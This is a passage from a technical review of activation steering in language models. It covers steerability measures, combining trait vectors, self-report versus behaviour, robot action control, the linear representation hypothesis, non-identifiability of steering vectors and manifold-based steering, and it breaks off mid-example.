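A dependable measurement of the activations would be a better guide than a label to how well a behaviour can be steered, but the evidence for one is mixed. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours steer better when their positive and negative activations are well separated, as measured by the index d′. Bas and Novak tested a similar idea on their 50 behaviours and found almost no correlation between separation and trait score (−0.045, p = 0.756). With 50 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.24, so the result counts against a strong link but doesn't exclude a weak one.

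The two teams measured separation differently. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the means, whereas d′ divides that difference by the spread within the groups. Suppose one behaviour has means 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 10 in each group, while another has means 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first behaviour has the larger raw difference but the smaller d′, 1 compared with 4.

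It is unclear whether the raw difference is between activations. Bas and Novak describe it that way in one place, but in another they describe it as the difference between the trait scores of the texts used to build the vector. If they used trait scores, their result has no bearing on geometry.

The two studies also measured success differently. Braun and colleagues measured the change in the model's preference, while Bas and Novak measured how strongly the finished text showed the behaviour, including whatever the model would have shown without steering. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the trait score rose with steering strength up to a peak and then fell. A behaviour with a large raw separation also has a longer steering vector, so at the same strength it may already be past its peak.

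Another of their results suggests that raw distance is the wrong measure. When they used more examples to compute a vector, the distance between the averages shrank, but steering improved and they could apply the vector at higher strengths before the text became incoherent. Accidental differences between the two sets of examples make the vector longer but no more accurate, and using more examples averages them out.

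So the missing correlation does not refute the claim about d′, but the support for that claim is narrow because Braun and colleagues tested it only on two-answer questions and one model.

### New tasks and several traits at once

A vector that works on the prompts used to tune it may still fail on the task it was meant for. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as "Describe the benefits of regular exercise", and then had the models summarise documents and write emails. Many traits became weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. Second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, however, was much stronger on the new tasks, although it had been one of the worst traits on the short questions.

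Some of this change may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1 mini scored the short questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, using different instructions. A trait that rose from nearly the bottom of the first scale to a good score on the second could have been scored more generously without changing much in the text. The experiment shows that success on the tuning prompts poorly predicts success elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model's behaviour rather than the scoring.

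People usually want more than one quality in a text. Under the linear representation hypothesis, features combine by addition, so adding two vectors should produce both traits. Subbiah and colleagues tested several ways of combining two vectors on the short questions, with the original judge. In every case, the traits were at least 15 points weaker than when each vector was used alone.

The methods failed in two ways. One method removed from the second vector the part that lay along the first, then kept each vector at the strength that had suited it on its own. In Llama, trait expression fell by 16 points, the smallest loss of all, but coherence fell to 56. In Qwen, trait expression fell by 28 points and coherence fell to 37. Another method scaled both vectors to length 1, averaged them and multiplied the result by a fixed strength. Coherence stayed at 76 or above, but trait expression fell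 by 20 to 40 points, and one trait often dominated.

The averaging method weakens the push towards each trait as more traits are added. The average of n vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, has a length of 1/√n and a component of 1/n along each of them. With four traits, each gets a quarter of the push it would have had alone, and the whole perturbation is half as long as a single vector would be. This probably explains why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added more traits by this method, since a shorter perturbation disturbs the model less. On summaries and emails with four traits, most methods scored zero or below for expressing what the user wanted.

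Raising the strength would restore the push for each trait, but it would also bring the total perturbation closer to the size at which the other methods produced incoherent text. The sum of four perpendicular trait vectors at full strength is twice as long as one vector. Subbiah and colleagues did not search for the best strength for every combination, so better results are probably possible, but someone would have to repeat the search for each new set of traits.

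### What a model says about itself and what it does

Many steering experiments measure behaviour by asking the model about it. For example, they might judge a risk-taking vector by whether the model agrees that it enjoys taking risks. This test is sound only if the vector also makes the model take more risks. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer.

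Two games measured behaviour. The model decides how many cards to turn over in one and how many times to pump up a balloon in the other, and each step can increase the reward but may also cause a loss. Two questionnaires collected self-reports, one about personality in general and one about willingness to take risks. The researchers added each vector at the same layers and strength in all four tests. As a control, they added random vectors in the same way, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random result.

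They built the vectors in nine ways, which differ mainly in where the contrast comes from:

- Five methods used descriptions of a person, either a risk-taker or someone with a matching personality profile. Their vectors passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of the 40 tests of behaviour.
- Two methods used the model's own decisions, contrasting game situations in which it took more risk with those in which it took less. These vectors changed behaviour in all 16 tests, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations, but changed self-report only weakly and inconsistently.
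- Two methods used instructions for a particular game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". Only these reached both, with 11 of 16 tests of behaviour and 24 of 32 of self-report.

In all four models, a vector made from a description of a risk-taker changed the model's self-reports but not its behaviour. Applying such vectors at higher strengths did not make them affect behaviour.

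Much of the instruction vectors' success came from the wording of the instructions. "Flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to take risks, but also to choose a large number, and a vector that pushes the model towards large numbers will raise the count of cards without changing its appetite for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for such shortcuts and removed those directions from the steering vectors. Only 32% of the instruction vectors' effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer passed the threshold at any strength they tried. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect. The correction may remove somewhat too much, since taking a risk in these games partly means choosing a larger number.

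Even the strongest vectors were largely task-specific. Those built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. One possible reason is that when a model turns over many cards, doing so is often sensible. A vector built from the contrast between turning over many cards and few could therefore partly represent a favourable set of cards, which would be irrelevant in the balloon-pumping game.

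The vectors that moved behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report, so Kocielnik and colleagues tried combining them. Adding one of each shifted both behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report vector made the model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or the other way round, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. To count as a success, both measures only had to move the right way, however little. That is a lower standard than in the writing experiments, where combining vectors looked less successful. Giving more weight to the self-report vector also weakened the effect on behaviour.

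These results cover one trait, and each game records a single decision, not a long series of actions. They still give reason to distrust any claims about behaviour that are based on a steered model's answers to a questionnaire.

### Graded control of robot actions

Some of the most orderly results come from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movement commands for robots. These models contain a transformer much like a language model's, so the same interventions are possible. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout to predict a quantity such as vertical movement from the activations, then pushed the activations along the readout's weight vector.

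As the strength of the shift increased, the average command to the robot changed by steps in the expected order. This held for all six continuous dimensions of movement and for two models that generate their actions in different ways. The command to open or close the gripper, which has only two values, responded less regularly. These results are averages over 50 simulated episodes and could hide reversals in individual cases. Still, a change in a physical quantity is much easier to check than a judge's opinion of a text's tone.

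For control during a task, Buurmeijer and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with one that depends on the current activation. Let w be the readout's weight vector and r(h) = w·h + b its prediction for activation h. If the prediction is below a minimum t, the controller adds

u = (t − r(h)) w / (w·w)

which is the smallest change that brings the prediction up to t. If the prediction is already within the desired range, the controller adds nothing.

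The earlier two-dimensional example, with w = (1, −1), b = 0 and a minimum of 1, shows the difference. The activation (1, 2) has a prediction of −1 and moves to (2, 1). The activation (−3, 2) has a prediction of −5 and moves three times as far, to (0, −1). Both then have a prediction of 1. A fixed vector long enough for the second activation would have pushed the first one's prediction well past 1.

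They tested the controller on one model, π0.5, in simulation and on a real robot arm, and compared it with an existing method that sets chosen internal values to a constant. The table shows the share of trials with the preferred outcome, based on 100 trials for the bottle and 50 for each of the others.

| Preferred outcome | No steering | Fixed values | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 3% | 73% |
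| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 94% | 100% |

The fixed method did well with the bowls but made the robot's grasp of the bottle much worse, so its success on one task was a poor guide to its success on the next. The adaptive controller improved performance on all four tasks. However, it needed labelled examples of each outcome to fit its readout, which makes it less ready to use than a mean-difference vector from a few prompts. Its formula also guarantees only the readout's prediction, and the robot can still act differently. In 26% of the steered mug trials, the robot gripped the mug by the rim, with one gripper finger in the coffee.

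## Whether a direction in activation space stands for a feature

Buurmeijer and colleagues could keep their readout's prediction within a chosen range, yet the robot still sometimes gripped the mug by the rim. Steering would be more dependable if the direction an experimenter pushes along were one that the model itself uses to represent a feature. The usual argument that it is has four steps:

1. A model represents each feature as a direction in activation space.
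2. Adding two directions gives the model both features.
3. Scaling a direction makes its feature stronger or weaker.
4. A vector that produces the intended behaviour has therefore found the feature.

The first three steps make up the linear representation hypothesis. If they held for every feature, two vectors could be added together without interfering with each other, and changing the steering strength would adjust the effect gradually. The fourth step can fail even when the first three hold. For example, a vector could make text more cheerful by raising the scores of a few cheerful words, without changing whatever the model uses to represent mood.

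### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between the strong and weak forms of the hypothesis to a 2024 essay by Smith. The strong form covers every feature, while the weak form covers only some. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and researchers have proposed several, including a circle on which language models arrange the days of the week.

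*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that such circles can arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. But it finds signs of "value-coding" features, which store a number as a position along a line. These satisfy step 1 but not steps 2 and 3. If a model stores latitude this way, doubling a latitude of 50 degrees gives 100, which is not a valid latitude, let alone a stronger version of the same place.

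The weak form of the hypothesis has plenty of support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that linear classifiers can read properties from activations, that sparse autoencoders can find usable directions, and that steering along single directions can succeed. It concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. Counting steering as evidence risks circular reasoning. If an experiment supports the hypothesis because its vector worked, the hypothesis can't then be used to prove that the same vector stands for a feature.

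Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form should be called a hypothesis, because hardly any result could refute it. Results for one feature in one model are also weak evidence about other features or newer models. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for example, researchers found a linear representation of the link between countries and their capitals, which often occur together in text, but not of the link between companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often.

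How researchers define a feature can determine whether they find a direction for it. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used its activations to predict whether a stone was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Classifiers that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" were right 99% of the time at the fourth of seven layers. Someone who tested only for colour would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

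Some theorems derive linear structure from the way language models predict text, but as Lee and colleagues point out, these cover only the last layer. There the model scores each token by the dot product h·u, where h is the activation and u is a fixed vector for that token. Adding αv to h changes the score by exactly αv·u, so doubling α doubles the change. Most steering is done at earlier layers, and the theorems don't cover how the many nonlinear layers that follow transform the added vector.

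### One vector with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested steps 2 and 3 with vectors found by gradient descent. The training objective rewards a vector for making desired responses more likely, and adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Objectives of this type generally have the form

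L(v) = −log p(y | x, v) + λ · KL

where y is a desired response to the prompt x, p is its probability with the vector added, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training makes L as small as possible. The penalty usually serves to keep the vector from disturbing the model's predictions more than the task requires.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector v for use at four strengths. At each strength, it steers the model toward one of four tasks and not the other three. One task is negative sentiment, meaning that another language model should judge the response to be negative. Hewitt chose this task because responses to the prompts, such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop, tend to be slightly positive by default. According to step 3, a larger multiple of a negative-sentiment vector should make the response more negative, at least until the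 text breaks down. In this experiment, a larger multiple instead switches the model to another of the four tasks.

The second experiment produced two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. If adding directions combined features, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

A very small network can do the same thing. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 0) and steering moves it to (x, y). The next layer has three units, which compute r(x − y), r(y − x) and r(x + y − 1), where r replaces negative values with zero. Each unit triggers a different behaviour.

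| Vector added | r(x − y) | r(y − x) | r(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector alone triggers its own behaviour, and the sum triggers only the third behaviour. The same kind of unit can also make one vector have different effects at different strengths. The combination r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3) is zero until α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, falls back to zero at α = 3 and stays there. Four such combinations with different thresholds would respond to four separate ranges of strength of the same vector. A language model has thousands of nonlinear units in each layer that gradient descent could combine in these ways.

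In this small network, though, every unit still reads the activation along a fixed direction. Hewitt's results are therefore compatible with a model that reads its features linearly and then applies thresholds to them. But someone who wants to use steering needs a vector's effect to grow with its strength and to survive the addition of a second vector, and the results show that neither can be assumed.

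### Are optimised vectors natural enough to count?

One objection is that gradient descent searched for vectors with these odd properties, and may have found combinations that never occur when the model runs normally. Mean-difference vectors and the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders come from the model's own activations, so they might be less likely to have these properties.

Hewitt disagrees that vectors made by averaging activations are more natural than optimised ones, because optimised vectors steer better and damage the text's quality less, and because an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is itself a strange object. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

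The first part of this reply is weak, because better steering shows only that optimised vectors are useful, and whether a useful vector corresponds to a feature is still in dispute. The experiments also show only that such vectors exist, not that the usual methods often produce them. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which treats steering as a constant shift proportional to its strength, predicted Llama's answers well at strengths it had not been fitted to, so their mean-difference vectors evidently did scale over the range they tested.

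The request for a definition is harder to answer, but one possibility is to base it on individual neurons. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so a natural vector could be defined as one that the model itself adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering with neurons' own output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

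This definition would need further restrictions to exclude Hewitt's vectors. A layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of neurons can produce almost any vector. The definition would have to be limited to single neurons, or to combinations and strengths that occur on ordinary text. Even a single neuron's vector could have an unfamiliar effect at a strength the neuron never reaches without intervention.

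Hewitt accepts the weaker claim that some directions are truly linear, and that a model can use a direction linearly in some contexts. The disagreement is about whether people working on safety should rely on this linearity. Hewitt thinks they should expect a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and put their effort into strong evaluations.

### Many vectors with the same effect

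Even if a vector scales and combines as intended, its effect on the model's outputs might not reveal which direction caused that effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that it can't. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, gives the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength.

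Their argument starts from the effect of a small push. If o(h) is the list of logits that the model computes from activation h, then

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Now suppose there is a nonzero vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J, and adding one leaves the approximate output alone:

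J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

So v + βv₀ has the same effect as v for any number β, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. These all point in different directions unless v and v₀ lie along the same line.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the only output was the margin h₁ − h₂, so the Jacobian is (1, −1) and the vector (1, 1) is in its null space. The steering vectors (2, −1), (5, 2) and (−8, −11) all raise the margin by 3, even though the cosine similarity between the first and the last is −0.16.

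Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a mean-difference vector v from 50 prompt pairs and added it at the middle layer. Then they added random vectors at right angles to v and compared the results with those from v alone on 100 new prompts. Separate classifiers scored each output from 0 to 1 for the trait.

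The differences are reported as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, a d of 0.12 would be a difference of 0.024.

They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference between their effects stayed below d = 0.27 for every trait and model. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but their effects differed by only d = 0.19.

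### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers only weak steering, because the error of its linear approximation grows with the square of the steering strength. Two vectors with the same effect at low strength could therefore have different effects at the strengths people use.

The null space also changes with the input. Suppose the output is the product h₁h₂. At the activation (1, 2), the Jacobian is (2, 1), so adding a small multiple of (1, −2) has no first-order effect. At (2, 1), the Jacobian is (1, 2), and the same vector changes the output at a rate of 1 − 4 = −3. The definition of equivalence requires two vectors to match on every prompt, so v₀ must be in the null space for every prompt. The proof uses a single J and doesn't show that the null spaces for different prompts share any nonzero vector.

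Even for a single prompt, there may not be an exact null space. In the two-dimensional example, the null space exists because the margin is the only output. If an experimenter also observes h₁ + h₂, then (2, −1) raises it by 1 and (5, 2) raises it by 7, so the two are no longer equivalent, and no nonzero vector leaves both outputs unchanged. Both models have more than a hundred thousand logits, one per vocabulary token, while a Llama activation has 4,096 entries. With so many more outputs than dimensions, a language model's Jacobian could easily rule out every nonzero v₀ in the same way.

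Venkatesh and Kurapath answer that the Jacobian's effective rank is low, meaning that most directions have very little influence. They estimate that 94% of Llama's activation space and 86% of Qwen's is inert, though their own formula gives 98.6% and 93.2%. But they measured how activations vary over 200 prompts, not how outputs respond to changes. Two hundred activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, whatever the later layers are sensitive to. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions in which activations don't vary are the ones that don't affect the output. *power steering behavior steering via layer to layer jacobian* describes a direct but partial estimate, which finds the most influential directions between two layers in about 15 forward passes.

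The remaining claim is approximate. If some directions have little effect on the output over the prompts and strengths that matter, we can't tell from the model's behaviour how much of them a steering vector should contain. This is weaker than the claim that unrelated vectors are interchangeable, but it is very likely true and is enough to undermine step 4.

### What the equivalence tests measured

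The test with random vectors supports at most the approximate claim. It adds a vector v⊥ at right angles to v, so the sum v + v⊥ still contains all of v. A small effect from v⊥ shows that steering tolerates some noise, but not that a different vector could replace v. The noise may also have been small. Each v⊥ has length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the length of v. If v had length 5, the sum would point within about 11 degrees of v.

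In an appendix, they used a v⊥ of the same length as v and measured the logits directly. Adding it moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Such vectors are clearly not in the null space, even if a formality classifier gives similar scores.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding v⊥ moved the logits only 47% to 73% as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v changes the activations more. The random vector is roughly at right angles to v, so the two are about √2 times their length apart. If logits moved in proportion to activations, the expected ratio would be about 1/√2, or 71%. All five ratios for Qwen are between 67% and 73%. Llama's are lower, from 47% to 68%, which is some evidence that v⊥ matters less in Llama than its length would suggest.

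The comparison with the principal component would be much stronger evidence, since that vector doesn't contain v. But two vectors with hardly any effect would also look equivalent, because Cohen's d measures the difference between the two steered outputs and would be near zero if neither vector had changed the trait.

There is reason to suspect that this happened. A principal component defines a line, and the choice of which way along it is positive is arbitrary. If pushing one way makes text more formal, pushing the other way should generally make it less formal. Three of the ten cosine similarities are negative, so Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't choose the signs to match v. If the signs were arbitrary and the effects strong, about half of the comparisons should have shown large differences, but none did. Comparing the text produced with each vector to text produced without steering would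 show whether the effects were strong.

In another of their experiments, which compared v with v + v⊥ on new topics and genres, the effects were less equivalent. Cohen's d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance makes d smaller for any given gap between averages.

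Two other studies give better evidence that different vectors can have much the same effect. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types and found that they gave very different vectors for the same behaviour, but all of them worked on average. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but their effects overlapped, apparently along a single scale of how independently the model acts.

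The angle between two activation vectors can change without changing what the network computes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the evidence for the hypothesis depends on a choice of how to measure lengths and angles, though the hypothesis itself does not. Suppose someone triples the first entry of every activation vector and divides the next layer's matching weights by three. The next layer computes exactly what it did before, but the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

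### A vector that works and a vector that represents

A steering vector works if adding it changes the model's behaviour as intended. It represents a feature if the model's activations move along that direction when an ordinary input contains the feature, and later layers use that movement. Showing that a vector represents a feature therefore requires evidence from the unsteered model.

Even when a feature is linear, the direction that represents it can differ from the direction that detects it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the activation contains when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which is used to measure how much of the feature is there. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) then recover the two features without error,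 because each is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector. Adding the representation vector for "cat" raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged, whereas adding the probe vector raises the "cat" reading by 2 and lowers the "happy" reading by 1.

Adding a direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds such cases and suggests that they may partly explain why methods that choose vectors by how well they detect a concept have variable results. To illustrate, suppose activations (h₁, h₂) are at (2, 1) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, and the model expresses the concept more strongly when h₁ − h₂ is larger. The direction (0, 1) separates the two groups, with readings of 1 and 0. But adding it lowers h₁ − h₂ by 1, so the model expresses the concept less.

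In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla looked for the opposite mismatch, in which a vector produces a concept without matching its representation. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shukla broke each steering vector down into the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, but were nearly at right angles to the features for their intended concepts. Vectors computed without training overlapped with some features, mostly those for formatting and syntax.

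These results depend on the autoencoder having the right feature and on someone having labelled it correctly. If the dictionary splits a concept among many entries, a good vector could fail the test. But the results show that strong steering doesn't require a match with the features researchers currently use to describe a model.

Failure to steer is equally poor evidence that a feature is absent. Billa distinguishes two cases. The model may not yet have computed the concept at a given layer, so no vector can steer it there, or the concept may be present in a form the output readout can't use. In the second case, a mean-difference vector fails, but another method might succeed. Capital cities in Gemma 2 2B are an example of this second case.

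## Whether a steered activation is one the model would reach by itself

Even when a steering vector points along a direction the model uses, adding it can produce an activation that no ordinary input would produce. Training adjusts the model's later layers according to the activations that arise from training text, and does not directly constrain how those layers respond to others. They may still respond sensibly, since networks often generalise. But the output could become garbled, or the model could produce the intended output through a computation it never otherwise performs. In the second case, steering works but reveals little about how the model normally produces the behaviour.

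### Days of the week on a circle

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" When they averaged the activations for each correct answer, the seven averages formed a ring in calendar order. Months also formed a ring, while letters and ages lay along open curves. A model's activation manifold is the curved region that its activations occupy on ordinary inputs.

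To fit the ring, they recorded the residual stream after layer 28 at the last token of 49 questions. They kept the 64 directions along which these activations varied most, averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages. Each point on the curve has a coordinate u, its angle around the ring, and the function s converts u into an activation.

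Let h₀ be the average activation for Monday and h₁ the average for Thursday. The straight path between them is

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. This equals h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), which is steering with a mean-difference vector at strength t. The curved path is

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of Monday and Thursday. It moves the coordinate steadily and looks up the matching activation, so it never leaves the curve.

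Wurgaft and colleagues put 50 points from each path into the model and recorded its answers. Along the curved path, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, but along the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of straight paths, tokens unrelated to the question sometimes had more combined probability than any single answer.

A circle of radius 1, with the seven days spaced evenly around it, shows why this might happen. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, the activation lies between Tuesday and Wednesday at a distance of 1 from the centre. Halfway along the straight line, it points in the same direction but is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distances from the seven days then range from 0.8 to 1.2, so no day is clearly the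 closest.

The table compares the two kinds of geometry on all four tasks. The first two columns of numbers show how well the distance between two activations predicts the difference between the model's unsteered outputs. The last two show the total distance, along the path, between the steered outputs and a curve fitted to unsteered ones, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along the curve | Straying, straight path | Straying, curved path |
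|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The high correlations along the curve are partly a result of how the distances were measured. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured differences between outputs along a fitted curve, and both curves pass through the same answers in the same order. Going from age 20 to age 60 crosses 40 segments on each curve. If the segments on each curve have roughly equal lengths, distances along the two curves will correlate almost perfectly, however the model uses its activations.

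A search in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations, gives better evidence. An optimiser started from a straight line and searched for activations that would produce a chosen path along the output curve. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the fit to the curve (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, and the fit also improved in the other three tasks. The optimiser was not given the fitted curve, but it could search only within 32 directions along which natural activations vary.

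### How much of the gain comes from the curve

At each step of the straight path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation, which erased everything else it contained about the question. On the curved path, they replaced only the 64 chosen components. Some of the straight path's poor results could come from this lost information rather than the path's shape.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) compared the paths on the same four tasks, with both limited to the 64 components, and the curve's advantage nearly vanished. On weekdays, the straying score was 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line, and on months and ages the straight line did slightly better. (The scores aren't comparable with those in the table.) But neither path steered well on weekdays, so their similar scores there don't show that they're equally good. Even at the end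 of the path, the intended day was the top answer for only 29% of pairs, and at most points along it the top token wasn't a day at all. This may be partly because the experiment used a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

They also developed a method that needs only a list of the possible answers, not labelled questions or a known order of answers. It trains a small network to place activations close together when they lead to similar outputs, then looks for paths that are short by that measure. Its outputs strayed much less than those of the straight path on weekdays (0.0085) and less on months (0.046, compared with 0.112). With more possible answers, they strayed more than those of the straight path, both on letters (0.035, compared with 0.026) and on ages (0.53, compared with 0.19). This method replaces the whole activation, so whole replacement doesn't by itself make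 outputs unnatural. There is still no test in which a straight and a curved path both replace the whole activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended their method to two dimensions by assigning unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showing the model a long random walk over it. The activations formed a curved sheet, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the model's position in one direction on the grid while barely changing it in the other. In a small video model of a car in a valley, moving the activations along a straight path produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while following the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the car model's "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight distances, but this is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from the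 activations' own distances to reference points, not from the frames.

In all of these tasks, the possible answers are known, and their order or layout is also known except in Oozeer and colleagues' method. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the unreliability other researchers have found comes from steering in a straight line when the representations are curved. They did not test this on refusal, sycophancy or any other behaviour that shows up over a whole response, and it's not obvious what curve one would fit for those.

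### The right mean with the wrong spread

Steering along a straight line can also change a quantity unintentionally. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's activations formed a curve.

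They then steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, aiming for a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation of 100. Steering with a mean-difference vector moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the distribution much wider, while following the curve kept the width roughly constant. When they steered with the weights of trained linear classifiers, a single direction also widened the distribution, and a direction that changed with the mean preserved the width only between about 300 and 500.

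Nothing about the task requires a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number n is

nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²) + c

where c is the same for every n. The mean appears only in the first term that varies with n, and it appears linearly. Averaging these scores for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly the scores for a mean of 500, with the same width. A model with a linear readout could store the mean along a straight line, but this one evidently doesn't.

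The model also makes wide predictions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The steered activations could resemble the model's activations during this period of uncertainty. The extra width shows that steering had an unintended effect, but not that it produced an activation the model would never reach by itself. The experiments also cover only numerical prompts.

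### Pathways that are silent on ordinary inputs

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an altered activation as divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that natural inputs of the intended class produce. So even an activation typical of Monday is divergent if the intended class was Thursday.

Steering can easily produce activations that the model would not reach by itself. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping entries between natural activations will eventually produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found such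 divergence in real networks with three common methods: mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swaps of learned subspaces.

Some divergence is harmless. For example, adding a vector in the null space of the next layer's weights doesn't change that layer's output. Raising a value from 2 to 5 also makes no difference if later computation depends only on whether the value is positive. Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the layer's output could still mislead someone studying what each weight contributes.

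Their example of harmful divergence is a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
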